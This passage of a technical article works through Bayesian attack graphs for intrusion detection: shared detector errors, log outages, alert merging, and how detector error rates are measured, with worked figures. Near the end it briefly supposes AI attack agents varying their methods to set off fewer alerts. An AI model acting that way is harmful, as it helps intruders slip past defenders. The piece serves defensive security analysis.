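| Nothing compromised | 0.98 | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9217 = 0.9256 | 99.58% |
| W only | 0.014 | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1940 = 0.2343 | 0.36% |
| W and C | 0.0036 | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0792 = 0.1252 | 0.049% |
| W, C and S | 0.0024 | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0080 = 0.0576 | 0.015% |

P(S) is now about 0.015%, or 1 in 6,600, which is seven times the figure that assumes independence. Outages account for 87% of P(S), so better detectors would hardly reduce it. Even if all three caught every intruder while running, P(S) would still be 0.013%.

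This calculation assumes that outages are independent of the intruder. If the intruder can affect logging, silence is even weaker evidence. For example, if the probability of an outage is 50% once the intruder has reached the store and 5% otherwise, silence lowers P(S) only to 0.13%, more than half its prior. If the intruder always stopped the logs, silence would slightly raise P(S), to 0.26%.

Zomlot and colleagues do not treat a detector's silence as evidence in their model. They argue that estimates of how often a detector misses attacks are less trustworthy than estimates of how often its alerts are right, because an attack may happen in a way nobody has thought to look for. This is a reasonable precaution when the detectors look only for known signatures. But it also means ignoring silence from a working detector on the store, which can be strong evidence that the intruder hasn't reached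 it.

### Merging related alerts

The easiest remedy is to merge alerts with a common cause before they enter the graph. This is one task of alert correlation, which also links the steps of an attack and picks out the alerts most worth an analyst's time. *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) describes a method by Wang and colleagues that stores only the latest alert for each exploit in the attack graph. The paper presents this as a way to save memory, but the method also prevents repeated alerts from counting as new evidence. To show when the intruder arrived, it would also need to keep the time of the first alert.

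Merging the two alerts on the store into one gives a 17.8% probability of compromise. That is correct if the second detector only ever copies the first, but if the detectors are independent, the probability is 95%. An analyst should therefore merge alerts because they share a cause, not just because they share a target.

Even finding alerts about the same event can be difficult. Asad, Adhikari and Gashi (2023), in *A perspective–retrospective analysis of diversity...*, ran Snort and Suricata on the same recorded traffic. They first matched alerts by time, source and destination addresses, and source and destination ports. They found little overlap, because the two products often raised alerts on slightly earlier or later connections in the same attack, with different times and source ports. They then dropped time and source port and matched on the remaining fields. Looser matching finds more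 true pairs, but it may also merge unrelated alerts about the same two busy machines.

Missed alerts cause the opposite error. According to *Integrating Innate and Adaptive Immunity for Intrusion Detection* (2010), a correlation program can split one attack into several when the alert that would link its parts is missing. The program can assume that an alert is missing, but the reason is often unclear. The detector may have lost some network traffic, the attacker may have varied a known method, or the attack may have followed a route that isn't in the graph.

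### A node for the common cause

Merging discards the second alert, whereas a common-cause node keeps it and represents why the two might agree. The survey *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021) illustrates this structure with a locked door, which affects both the safety and the security of a building, so "door locked" is a parent of both in a Bayesian network. The survey notes that a shared parent can also make one child more likely and the other less likely.

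For the store, the shared parent could be a backup job that goes wrong one day in a thousand and always sets off both detectors when it does. If each detector's overall rates stay at 0.9 and 0.01, the job causes only a tenth of each detector's false alarms. Yet P(S) after two alerts is 64%, the same as with 10% copying.

The node's main advantage is that the analyst can check it. If the backup log shows that the job went wrong that day, the fault fully explains both alerts, and P(S) goes back to 0.24%. If the job ran normally, P(S) rises to 96%. Checking a maintenance record can therefore be more useful than adding a third detector, at least when the suspected cause is recorded.

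But each common cause needs its own probability and doubles the number of rows in the table of every sensor it affects. The table for the detector on S has two rows without the backup job, four with it and eight with a second cause. The graph also becomes more densely connected, which makes exact calculation slower. Nobody can add a node for a cause they haven't thought of, so some allowance for copying is still sensible.

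### A node for whether the detectors are working

A log outage is also a common cause. The graph gets a node for whether the log pipeline is working, with arrows to all three sensor nodes. If the pipeline is down, each sensor's table gives silence a probability of 1. Defenders can test the pipeline directly by regularly sending a test message through it, which provides evidence about this node.

If the test proves that the pipeline was working all day, silence from all three detectors again gives P(S) = 0.002%. If it proves that the pipeline was down all day, the silence provides no evidence and P(S) stays at 0.24%. If the test misses 10% of outages but never raises a false alarm, P(S) is 0.0035% when it reports no problem. The outage may itself be evidence if an intruder could have caused it. With the earlier figures of 50% and 5%, a confirmed outage raises P(S) to 2.3%.

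*Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) uses a related design for a machine that balances a pole on a moving cart. Each of its three sensors (a wheel encoder, a camera and a motion sensor) has a node for whether an attacker is falsifying its readings, and alerts update these nodes. To keep the calculation manageable, the paper assumes that attacks on different sensors are independent, on the grounds that a powerful attacker could target any of them. That seems more like a reason to doubt the assumption, since such an attacker could also target several at once.

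If each detector had an independent 5% chance of being down, silence from all three would give P(S) = 0.004%, about a quarter of the correct figure for a shared log pipeline. A separate health node for each detector is therefore not enough if one fault can stop them all.

Defenders might also try to infer a fault from the detectors' own reports. *A Probabilistic Model For Sensor Validation* (2013) does this for sensors whose readings are related. An error in one sensor makes its reading and those of the sensors most closely connected to it in the model look suspicious. If only one sensor has failed, the set of suspicious sensors can be used to identify it. A log outage breaks that condition. The method also assumes that every variable can be measured directly, but an intruder's access to the store cannot be.

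### Independent data sources

Separate log pipelines would make the 0.004% figure correct, but the company would have to pay for and maintain three of them. It faces a similar choice when buying a second detector, because the one with the lowest error rates may not be the one that works best with the first.

Littlewood and Strigini explain why with an equation:

P(both miss) = Qₐ × Q_b + covariance

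Qₐ and Q_b are the two detectors' overall probabilities of missing an attack. The covariance is positive if the detectors tend to miss the same attacks, and negative if each tends to catch the attacks the other misses. Even detectors that don't affect each other can miss the same attacks, because some attacks are harder to detect.

For example, suppose 80% of attacks on the store are ordinary and 20% are unusually quiet:

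| Detector | Misses ordinary attacks | Misses quiet attacks | Misses overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.5% | 40% | 10% |
| Similar second detector | 2.5% | 40% | 10% |
| Complementary second detector | 12% | 2% | 10% |

If the two detectors' misses are independent within each type of attack, 3.25% of attacks get past both the first detector and the similar one, while only 0.4% get past both the first and the complementary one. Multiplying the overall miss rates would give 1% for either pair, which is less than a third of the figure for the similar pair and 2.5 times the figure for the complementary pair.

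Littlewood and Strigini also derive a limit that holds even if detectors aren't independent within a type of attack. Together, two detectors can't miss more attacks of a given type than the better one misses alone, so the complementary pair misses at most 0.8 × 2.5% + 0.2 × 2% = 2.4% of attacks. Defenders need error rates for each type of attack to use this limit, but Littlewood and Strigini found that evaluations often gave only averages.

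In *Diversity with Intrusion Detection Systems*, Algaith, Elia and colleagues (2017) tested 36 pairs of detectors, made from nine configurations of four products, against SQL injection attacks on web applications. In these attacks, an attacker sends text that a website mistakenly runs as a database command. Pairs whose detectors monitored different things, such as web requests and database commands, generally did better than pairs of the same type of detector.

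In the smallest application, pairing the most sensitive web-request detector with the same product at a different threshold caught no more attacks. Pairing it with a database monitor or a customised version of Snort caught considerably more, with no extra false alarms. But this application received only 45 harmless requests, so the experiment is much better evidence about missed attacks than about shared false alarms. A detector that wrongly flags 2% of harmless requests would have a 40% chance of flagging none of the 45.

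Across all the pairs, raising an alarm when either detector alerted increased the detection rate by about 60% on average, but reduced the share of harmless requests correctly left alone by about 10%. Requiring both to alert had roughly the opposite effect. A Bayesian attack graph can avoid both rules by giving each combination of alerts and silence its own likelihood ratio. For a graph, the useful result of such an experiment is how often both detectors were wrong at once, because that count can replace the assumption that they err independently.

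These counts can go out of date. Asad and colleagues tested Snort and Suricata on two traffic recordings, using about 70 sets of rules from 2017 to 2020. On one recording, the rate at which both products detected the same malicious traffic rose by 36% between the 2019 and 2020 rules. Defenders who measure the overlap between two detectors should probably repeat the measurement after any large rule update.

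### What most combined systems assume

Research that combines attack graphs with detectors has paid little attention to these problems. The 73 papers in the March 2026 review by Agiollo and colleagues mostly leave the connection between graph and detectors fixed. They also typically use one graph and one source of alerts, so the question of whether two sources share errors may never arise. None of them combines all three uses the review identifies: building graphs from alerts, building graphs into detectors, and using graphs to check alerts.

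The reviewers write that researchers in the third group "generally" assume the graph is complete and reliable. The review doesn't count how many make this assumption, or how many of the 73 papers keep the connection fixed. About 90% of the 29 papers in the third group use detectors that monitor network traffic, and 73% use signature-based detectors. The reviewers also found no systematic study of how to prepare alerts for use with a graph, such as by merging related ones, and they call this a critical gap for practical use.

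Agiollo and colleagues built a demonstration program that relabels a reported attack as "harmless" if the attack graph has no path between the two machines involved. On recorded traffic this improved accuracy, even after the researchers added attack paths that didn't exist. But false paths only make the program keep alerts that it should have dropped. An incomplete graph is more dangerous, because a missing path makes the program drop a genuine alert.

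Omitting an attack path from a Bayesian attack graph also distorts its probabilities. In the example network, an alert on S with no alerts on W or C gives P(S) = 1.9%, because the only known route to the store runs through both. If there is also a 0.1% prior probability that an intruder has reached the store by a route missing from the graph, without touching the workstation or the credentials, the same observations give P(S) = 10%. The probability is higher because the lack of alerts on W and C is no evidence against an intruder who bypassed both.

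## Where detector error rates come from

The calculations so far take t and f as given, and the example network uses invented values. A company with a real graph needs real values, which product documentation seldom supplies. The graph requires rates for a particular event on a particular kind of machine over a fixed period, and vendors usually report something else.

### Converting rates between units

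Suppose a product has a false-positive rate of 0.001 per event. On a network that records a million events a day, that means about 1,000 false alarms a day. If the network has 500 equally busy machines, each one records 2,000 events and has two false alarms a day on average. For a graph that needs a rate per machine per day, the usual conversion is the probability of at least one false alarm among n events:

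f per day = 1 − (1 − f per event)ⁿ

With n = 2,000 this gives 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or 0.86. Since t can't exceed 1, an alert has a likelihood ratio of at most 1.16, so it provides almost no evidence of compromise. The workstation detector in the example network has f = 0.05 per day. To match that rate, the product could raise only about one false alarm per 39,000 events.

The formula assumes that false alarms are independent, but they tend to come in bursts. If the 1,000 daily false alarms came in ten bursts of 100, each on a different machine, only 2% of machines would have a false alarm that day, instead of 86%.

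Data from a real network suggest that alerts usually come in bursts. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied 115 million alerts from the security operations centre (the team that monitors the network for attacks) at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Machines averaged 0.14 alerts per four-hour period, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 12.65. Independent alerts at the same rate on every machine would have a standard deviation of about 0.37. Some of the difference arises because a few machines attract most of the alerts, but that also makes the formula unsafe.

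It is better to calculate the daily rate directly from counts than to use the conversion. The rate is the number of clean machine-days with at least one alert divided by the total number of clean machine-days.

Detection rates need a unit too. A detector with t = 0.3 per day has an 83% chance of raising at least one alert during a five-day attack, if the days are independent. A tester could truthfully report that the detector caught 83% of attacks, but an analyst who entered 0.83 as the daily rate would treat a day without alerts as much stronger evidence against an attack than it is. A related difficulty is deciding how much data a detector may examine before it counts as having missed the intrusion, which Axelsson calls the "unit of analysis" problem.

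### Axelsson's base-rate argument

The rarer intrusions are, the lower f has to be. Axelsson considers the same imaginary site as the earlier example, with 100,000 events a day. Each event is a group of ten log records, and two events a day are attempted intrusions, so the prior probability that an event is intrusive is 0.00002.

| Detection rate per event | False-positive rate per event | Genuine alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share genuine |
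|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.00001 | 2 | 1 | 66% |
| 0.7 | 0.00001 | 1.4 | 1 | 58% |
| 1.0 | 0.001 | 2 | 100 | 2% |

A hundredfold rise in f sharply reduces the share of alerts that are genuine, while missing 30% of the intrusions hardly changes it. Axelsson concludes that false alarms limit an intrusion detection system more than missed attacks do. The "base-rate fallacy" is the common mistake of judging an alert by the detector's accuracy without considering how rare the event is.

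Axelsson then compared this target of one false alarm in 100,000 events with published test results. Several detectors had rates ten to a thousand times too high, although the best came close. Axelsson also had to assume that a security officer would stop believing a system whose alerts were false half the time. There were no experiments on this in computer security, so he based the assumption on studies of operators in power stations and paper mills.

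The figure of two a day counts attempted intrusions. Successful ones are much rarer. The Illinois centre had 11 in about four years, or roughly one every 130 days. At that rate, a detector that caught every intrusion and raised just one false alarm a day would still produce about 130 false alerts for each genuine one. If anything, then, the argument understates the problem of false alarms for a graph whose nodes represent compromise. However, it treats each alert in isolation, while a graph or a filter can combine several weak alerts.

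### The false-positive rate and the share of false alerts

Analysts often use "false-positive rate" to mean the share of alerts that are false, which differs from f. For the detector on C, 85% of alerts are false, but f is 2% because its denominator includes the many clean days without an alert.

Risk-based alerting adds up the alerts about each machine or user and calls an analyst only when the total is high. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that reported the method had cut its "false positive rate" from 78% to 48%. These figures appear to be the share of alerts that were false, because if f were 48% for each machine on each day, the company would have a false alarm on nearly half its clean machines every day.

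Entering 0.48 in a sensor node as f, with t = 0.8, would give an alert a likelihood ratio of only 1.7. The correct ratio comes from turning Bayes' rule around:

likelihood ratio = odds that an alert is genuine ÷ prior odds

If 48% of alerts are false, the odds that an alert is genuine are 52 to 48. The likelihood ratio t/f is then about 53 if the prior for each machine on each day is 2%, and about 540 if it is 0.2%. Choosing between these ratios requires knowing how common intrusions were on the network where the company measured the share of false alerts. Even the right ratio is not enough to interpret the absence of an alert, which requires t and f separately.

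The share of alerts that are genuine also depends on the period counted. Uetz and colleagues assembled eight sets of alerts, in which the genuine share ranged from under 1% to 98%. The 98% came from a 19-minute recording of an attack, while a 27-day recording had 3%. During the same attack on one simulated company, a third of the alerts from Wazuh, which mainly monitors logs on individual machines, were genuine, compared with 0.5% of the alerts from Suricata, which monitors network traffic.

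Even a large and careful sample can give a figure that may not apply to ordinary machines. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) evaluates an AI agent that re-examines security incidents and raises alerts for malicious activity that earlier alerts missed. Over 120 days, customers at 208 organisations graded 1,088 of its alerts and judged 80.1% of them genuine (95% confidence interval 77.6% to 82.3%). But the agent examines only incidents that other software has picked out as important, and hidden malicious activity is far more common in those than on an ordinary machine.

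The paper's other figures allow a rough conversion. The agent raised alerts in 15% of the incidents it investigated, so about 12% produced genuine alerts and about 3% produced false ones. In a separate test, it found 66% of the malicious activity that the researchers hid from it. If that rate holds generally, about 18% of incidents contain hidden malicious activity. The false alerts then come from the other 82%, so f is roughly 3.7% per investigated incident and the likelihood ratio is about 18.

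This estimate is shaky because it assumes that each incident has at most one alert and that the graded alerts are typical. The 66% comes from only ten incidents and from a newer AI model than the one the customers graded. The estimate is also in the wrong unit for the example network. Still, it shows what a vendor would have to publish alongside the 80.1%.

### Staged attacks and the detection rate

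Defenders can estimate t directly by attacking their own network and counting how many of the attacks trigger alerts. If the detector catches 18 of 20 staged attacks, the estimate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. If t were 68%, there would be about a 2.5% chance of 18 or more detections, and if t were 99%, there would be about the same chance of 18 or fewer. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points on either side would take around 140 attacks.

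The interval accounts only for random sampling error. It assumes that the 20 attacks are independent and resemble the ones the company will face. Twenty runs of the same script would provide little more information than one. The 18 detections might also consist of all 15 noisy attacks and three of five quiet ones. If the company is concerned about a quiet intruder, the relevant result is three out of five, with an interval from 15% to 95%.

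The attacks at the Illinois centre suggest that this distinction matters a great deal. Yang and colleagues found that network alerts helped detect seven of the 11 successful attacks. Most of those alerts came from what the intruders did after breaking in, especially scanning for other machines and guessing passwords. The monitoring missed intruders who took only credentials or meeting notes, or who sent a small number of phishing emails.

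In one case from November 2021, an attacker got into a database server through an account with no password. The break-in set off no alert. Two minutes later, the attacker downloaded files and began using the server to scan hundreds of outside machines. The server produced 1,100 alerts before an analyst cut it off about three and a half hours after the break-in. Yang and colleagues write that detection could have been difficult if the attacker had stayed quiet. Staged attacks usually have to finish within days, so testers probably tend towards noisy ones.

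Detectors also miss more attacks of kinds their designers have not seen before. Axelsson describes a large test by Lincoln Laboratory for the US defence research agency DARPA, in which detection rates fell sharply for such attacks. False-alarm rates did not worsen in the same way, but Axelsson suspected this was because the harmless background traffic had stayed the same.

### Attack-free periods and the false-positive rate

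To estimate f, defenders can count alerts over a period when they believe nobody was attacking. If a detector raises no false alarms in 300 such days, its observed rate is zero, but using zero for f would make the next alert certain proof of compromise. An upper limit on f is more useful. If f were 1% per day, the chance of 300 days without a false alarm would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the data are compatible with any rate up to about 1%. A common shortcut for finding this limit is to divide 3 by the number of days.

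By the same shortcut, a limit of 0.01% would take 30,000 clean days. No company can monitor one weight store for that long, but it could pool 300 days of data from each of 100 machines if the machines were similar enough. At the Illinois centre, 2.3% of the targeted addresses accounted for 55% of the alerts, so a pooled average can be wrong for almost every machine in the pool.

Some of the days counted as clean may also have included undiscovered intrusions. Suppose a detector has a true f of 0.1% and a t of 90%, and an intruder was present on 1% of the supposedly clean days. Alerts on those days count as false alarms and raise the measured rate to 1.0%, ten times the true one. The same mistake would raise the workstation detector's rate only from 5% to 5.75%, so hidden intrusions proportionally inflate the measured rate most for detectors with the lowest true false alarm rates.

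Hidden intruders can also distort the detector. Defenders routinely switch off rules that seem to produce only false alarms. If an intruder was causing the alarms, switching off the rules lowers both the measured f and the real t. Axelsson raises the same concern about detectors that learn what is normal, because an attacker may be able to train them to treat an intrusion as normal.

### Analysts' labels

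An operations centre already has a large supply of evidence in its analysts' verdicts on past alerts, but these verdicts can't give t by themselves because a missed attack leaves no alert to label. Defenders must also count attacks they discovered in other ways. At the Illinois centre, network alerts detected seven of 11 attacks. Account owners reported two of the four missed attacks, and other people or tools found the other two. These counts give an interval for t of 31% to 89% per attack, though the true rate may be lower because they leave out any attack that nobody found.

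Analysts also make mistakes. According to *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents for investigating security incidents, experienced analysts under time pressure typically recognise 85–90% of genuine alerts and correctly reject 70–80% of false ones. At the better end of both ranges, analysts labelling 1,000 alerts, of which 50 are genuine, would confirm 45 of the genuine alerts and wrongly confirm 190 of the other 950. The records would then show 235 genuine alerts, nearly five times the real number.

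Some centres now leave the first verdict to AI, which can introduce a different error. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common designs of AI agent on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack. The designs wrongly dismissed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. The agents often closed an alert because a search found nothing, even when they had searched in the wrong place. If a detector raised alerts on 80% of attacks, its detection rate would appear to be about 48% when measured with labels from the best of the five designs. The researchers' own design, in which a second agent challenges each proposed verdict, missed 3.1% of attack alerts.

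Those results come from a recording of a simulated company, which is a poor source for f. In the sample, two rules that detect web server errors produced 220 alerts, all caused by the attack. An analyst using these data would set f to zero for both rules, although harmless visitors and broken links cause such errors on many public websites.

### Independent product tests

The best-known independent tests of commercial detectors are the ATT&CK Evaluations by MITRE, an American non-profit organisation. MITRE imitates known groups of attackers and records what each product detects, but doesn't rank the products. Eleven companies took part in the 2025 round, according to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025), and several advertised 100% detection. CrowdStrike (2025) announced "100% detection" and "zero false positives".

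Such results are hard to turn into t and f. A detection rate over the steps of two imitated attacks isn't a rate per day, and the steps of one attack are not independent trials. "Zero false positives" means little without the number of harmless actions in the test. Zero in 20, for example, would be compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 14% per action.

Vendors may also configure their products differently from the way customers do. Forrester's *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* explains that in an earlier round, vendors had a day to change their configuration, including by adding detection rules, and try again. A defender cannot retry after missing an attack, so the score from before the changes is the better estimate of t.

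The tests are more informative about which products often flag harmless activity. In CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors*, the head of the evaluations said that some vendors in the round before 2025 "had higher false-positive rates than detection rates". If the two rates cover comparable actions, an alert from such a product has a likelihood ratio below 1 and should lower the estimated probability of an attack. The harmless actions in the test may have been unusually suspicious, in which case the false-positive rate f would be lower on an ordinary day.

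Even testers can't always tell malicious activity from legitimate activity. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that three vendors blocked harmless activity in one of the 2025 tests. MITRE dropped another test, which involved tampering with the systems that verify users' identities, because the attack was too hard to distinguish from legitimate administration.

### Measurements from working operations centres

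Operations centres rarely publish their data, so there are only a few measurements from real networks:

| Source | Sample | Origin of the labels | Main measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 14.4 million alerts in 578 days at one research centre | Incident reports, automatic blocking and rules checked with analysts | Reasons for alerts |
| Teuwen and Zambon | About 30 million alerts in 390 days at two organisations | Incident reports | False alarms per rule per day |
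| Freitas and Gharib | 1,088 alerts in 120 days at 208 organisations | Customers' feedback | Share of alerts that are genuine |
| Uetz and colleagues | 15,060 alerts in six days on 44 servers | The researchers, who staged the attack | How well genuine alerts can be ranked above false ones |

None of them gives both t and f per machine per day. Yang and colleagues have the most detailed account of why alerts occur. For the 14.4 million alerts between December 2020 and July 2022, the reasons were:

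| Reason for the alert | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attempt | 3,948,645 | 27.37% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.91% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.72% |

A benign trigger is an alert that correctly matches its rule but has a legitimate explanation, such as a security company scanning the network at the centre's request. If a node represents an attempted attack, at least 27% of the alerts are genuine, and up to 51% could be if the unknown ones were also attempts. Nearly all of the alerts are false if the node instead represents a compromised machine.

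The 0.01% depends heavily on one attack. The database break-in of November 2021 accounts for 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts from successful attacks, and two other attacks account for the remaining 13. Without that break-in, the share of alerts from successful attacks would have been about one in a million. Counting machine-days with an alert instead of individual alerts would remove most of this instability.

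*Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen and Zambon, 2025) comes closer to a usable f. Its data come from a commercial operations centre that monitors a large educational institution and a medium-sized IT company. For each detection rule, Teuwen and Zambon took the number of alerts, subtracted the number of incidents the rule had helped to detect, and divided by the number of days the rule was active. About 80% of the rules that ever raised an alert did so less than once a day, while a very small fraction caused most of the unnecessary work. On a network with 50,000 addresses, one false alarm a day is a rate of 0.002% per address per day, if the alarms are evenly spread.

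Each rule therefore has its own f, and an average over a whole product can be far from the value for any particular rule. The method somewhat overstates f, because a real attack that triggers the same rule a thousand times counts as one detection and 999 false alarms. It also relies on the centre's claim, based on its dealings with its customers, that it had missed no incidents.

The same data show that t can change quickly. The centre updates its rules every day. Of the 42 incidents it detected, seven involved a rule that was at most a week old, and in four of those no other rule contributed. A centre that updated its rules once a month might have missed some of the four. Another ten incidents were detected only by rules that nobody had updated for more than two years, so deleting old rules to reduce noise can also cause a centre to miss incidents.

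Uetz and colleagues recorded alerts on a software company's production servers and staged an attack there. Excluding the 1,866 alerts from the attack, there were on average around 50 false alerts per server per day. If every server had at least one every day, a sensor node for "any alert today" would have f = 1 and provide no information.

A better sensor node would represent a pattern of alerts. Uetz and colleagues tested several ways to rank alerts and scored each one by the probability that it ranks a random genuine alert above a random false one. Ranking by the severity that the rule's author assigned scored 0.72 on average across the eight sets, and no better than chance on the production servers. Counting how many different rules raised alerts on the same machine within about an hour scored 0.87, and a weighted combination of methods scored 0.92. So a node for "several different rules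 within an hour" would probably have a much higher likelihood ratio than one for a single severe alert.

The values of t and f depend on where the defenders set the threshold, so these scores don't determine them. Hindsight also raises the scores, because the ranking of each alert uses later alerts as well as earlier ones. With only earlier alerts, the average score for the two methods that count nearby alerts fell from 0.79 to 0.70.

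Researchers without access to an operations centre have little data to work with. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) found no public dataset that fully combines analysts' real verdicts, records of their investigations and a long period of observation. It recommends at least six months of observation. The attack-graph papers that Agiollo and colleagues reviewed rely largely on laboratory recordings, simulations and hacking competitions.

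### AI-driven attacks and the age of the data

The Illinois alerts end in July 2022, and the commercial centre's alerts cover 390 days from June 2022. Both sets mostly predate attackers' use of AI agents that can carry out many steps of an intrusion on their own. The detection rates are the most doubtful figures. Network alerts revealed seven of the 11 attacks at Illinois, largely because the intruders were careless after breaking in. An AI agent told to avoid scanning and vary its methods might set off far fewer alerts, although one that tried everything quickly could set off more.

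False-positive rates may have changed as well. Automated attacks are easy to launch, so more attempts fail, and alerts on failed attempts count as false positives for any node that represents compromise. Companies also run AI agents, and an agent that logs in at night and reads thousands of files can look much like an intruder. A 2022 false-positive rate for alerts on unusual account behaviour is probably too low for a company that now has many such agents.

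Recent papers can rely on older attack data. Tsegai and colleagues (October 2026) and Uetz and colleagues (September 2026) both used the same older recording of a scripted attack on a simulated company, partly because it was the smallest of eight. In Tsegai and colleagues' sample, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from searching a website for hidden directories or scanning it for known flaws, which are among the noisiest things an attacker can do.

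AI agents could also improve the measurements by running hundreds of varied staged attacks where a human team could run only twenty. With 180 detections in 200 attacks, the interval for t would shrink to roughly 85–94%, but it would apply only to intruders who behave like those agents.

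## How much wrong error rates change the answer

Suppose the detector on S catches 18 of 20 staged attacks and raises no false alarms in 300 clean days, as in the earlier examples. Its t could then be anywhere from about 68% to 99%, and its f anywhere up to about 1%. When the next alert arrives, the uncertainty about f affects P(S), the probability that the intruder has reached the store, far more than the uncertainty about t does. With f at 1%, P(S) is 14% for the lowest t and 19% for the highest. With t at 90%, P(S) is 17.8% if f is 1%, 68% if f is 0.1%, and close to 100% if f is close to zero.

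### Errors in f and t after one alert

For a detector on the node in question, Bayes' rule gives the posterior p after an alert:

p ÷ (1 − p) = prior odds × t ÷ f

A small rise in f, written Δf, lowers the right-hand side by the fraction Δf ÷ f. On the left, a small change Δp changes p by the fraction Δp ÷ p and 1 − p by the fraction Δp ÷ (1 − p) in the opposite direction. Together these change the odds by the fraction Δp ÷ [p(1 − p)]. The two sides must change by the same fraction, so

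Δp ≈ −[p(1 − p) ÷ f] × Δf

The same steps for the detection rate give Δp ≈ [p(1 − p) ÷ t] × Δt.

After a lone alert on S, p is 0.178 and p(1 − p) is 0.146, so the multiplier is 14.6 for f but only 0.16 for t. If the true f is 0.011 instead of 0.010, the formula predicts a drop of 1.5 percentage points in P(S), and the exact drop is 1.35. The multiplier for f is 90 times the one for t because their ratio is t ÷ f, which is also the likelihood ratio of the alert. The answer therefore depends more on an accurate f when a detector's alerts are stronger evidence.

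The formula is only for small changes. For larger ones it is easier to use Bayes' rule again:

| t | f | P(S) after an alert | P(S) after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 68% | 0.024% |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 17.8% | 0.024% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 4.2% | 0.025% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 10.7% | 0.12% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 19.2% | 0.0024% |

In relative terms the two rates are equally important after an alert, because halving t has the same effect as doubling f. But a detector worth buying probably has a t between 0.5 and 1, so an estimate of t can't be wrong by much more than a factor of two. An estimate of f can easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

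The multiplier for f is largest when f is near zero. *Resilient Multi-Agent Target Localization and Tracking via BAG-Aware Mutual Information Maximization* uses f = 0, which makes P(S) 100% after an alert. Raising f to 0.001 lowers that probability to 68%.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when p is 50% and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 100%. Answers near either end are therefore sturdier, at least in percentage points. If the detectors on W, C and S all raise alerts, P(S) is 99.7%, 97.2% or 87.6% when the f of the detector on S is 0.001, 0.01 or 0.05. The same range of f moved the answer from 68% to 4.2% when the alert on S was the only evidence. (Detectors that copy each other's false alarms would take away much of this advantage.)

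### Errors in f and t after silence

When there is no alert, the prior odds are multiplied by (1 − t) ÷ (1 − f), so the multipliers become p(1 − p) ÷ (1 − t) for t and p(1 − p) ÷ (1 − f) for f. For the detector on S, 1 − t is 0.1 and 1 − f is 0.99, so a small error in t changes the probability about ten times as much as an equal error in f. Lowering t from 0.9 to 0.5 raises P(S) after no alert from 0.024% to 0.12%.

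The rise is only a tenth of a percentage point, but it makes the event five times as likely. The rise can be many percentage points when there is other evidence. After alerts on W and C and no alert on S, the same cut in t raises P(S) from 3.8% to 16.6%.

A defender who relies on silence needs to know whether the detector misses 10% of intruders or 1%, because P(S) is ten times as high in the first case. A test with 18 detections in 20 staged attacks doesn't show which rate is correct, but it would be adequate for a defender who only wanted to interpret alerts.

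### Errors elsewhere in the graph

The formulas above apply to a detector on the node in question. Chan and Darwiche (2011) prove in *When do Numbers Really Matter?* a limit that holds for any entry in a Bayesian network's tables, provided the variable the entry describes has two values. If the entry is x and the answer is p, a small change in x moves p by at most p(1 − p) ÷ [x(1 − x)] times as much. An analyst can use this limit without knowing anything else about the network.

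They also prove that, for a change of any size, the odds of the answer can't change by a larger factor than the odds of the entry. Suppose the workstation detector's f is 0.1 instead of 0.05. The odds of a false alarm rise by a factor of 2.11, so no odds in the network can change by a larger factor. After an alert on W, P(S) falls from 3.0% to 1.7%, and its odds fall by a factor of 1.78.

In one of Chan and Darwiche's examples, there is a report that people are leaving a building, but there is no smoke. The network gives a 50% probability that somebody has tampered with the fire alarm. Lowering the rate of false reports by about half a percentage point, from 0.01 to 0.0047, raises this to 65%. According to Chan and Darwiche, the answer is least robust when the table entry is near 0 or 1 and the answer itself is near the middle. Both conditions tend to hold for a good detector, because its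 f is close to zero by design and defenders most need the calculation when the answer is not obvious.

Matthews and colleagues also propose a quick measure of an attack graph's sensitivity to the prior probabilities of its leaves, but it does not cover the detectors' error rates.

### When the error rate itself is uncertain

Defenders rarely have a single value for f. Suppose the f of the detector on S is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.019, because nobody yet knows how noisy normal activity on the store is. For a single alert, only the average of these values matters, because it is the chance of a false alarm on a clean day. The average is 0.01, so P(S) after one alert is again 17.8%.

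The alert is itself evidence about f, because a noisy detector raises more alerts. After the alert, the probability that f is 0.019 rises from 50% to 87%. Simply averaging the posteriors for the two rates, 68% and 10%, gives 39%, which is wrong because it ignores this evidence.

The average also has to be the ordinary mean, which can be far from the middle guess. An analyst might consider 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 equally likely values of f. Their mean is 0.037, so one alert gives P(S) = 5.5%. Using the middle value, 0.01, would give 17.8%.

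With repeated alerts, the spread matters as well as the average. Suppose the store has two copies of the same product, which share the same unknown f but otherwise make errors independently. Both raise a false alarm on the same day with probability f². The mean of f² is

(0.001² + 0.019²) ÷ 2 = 0.000181

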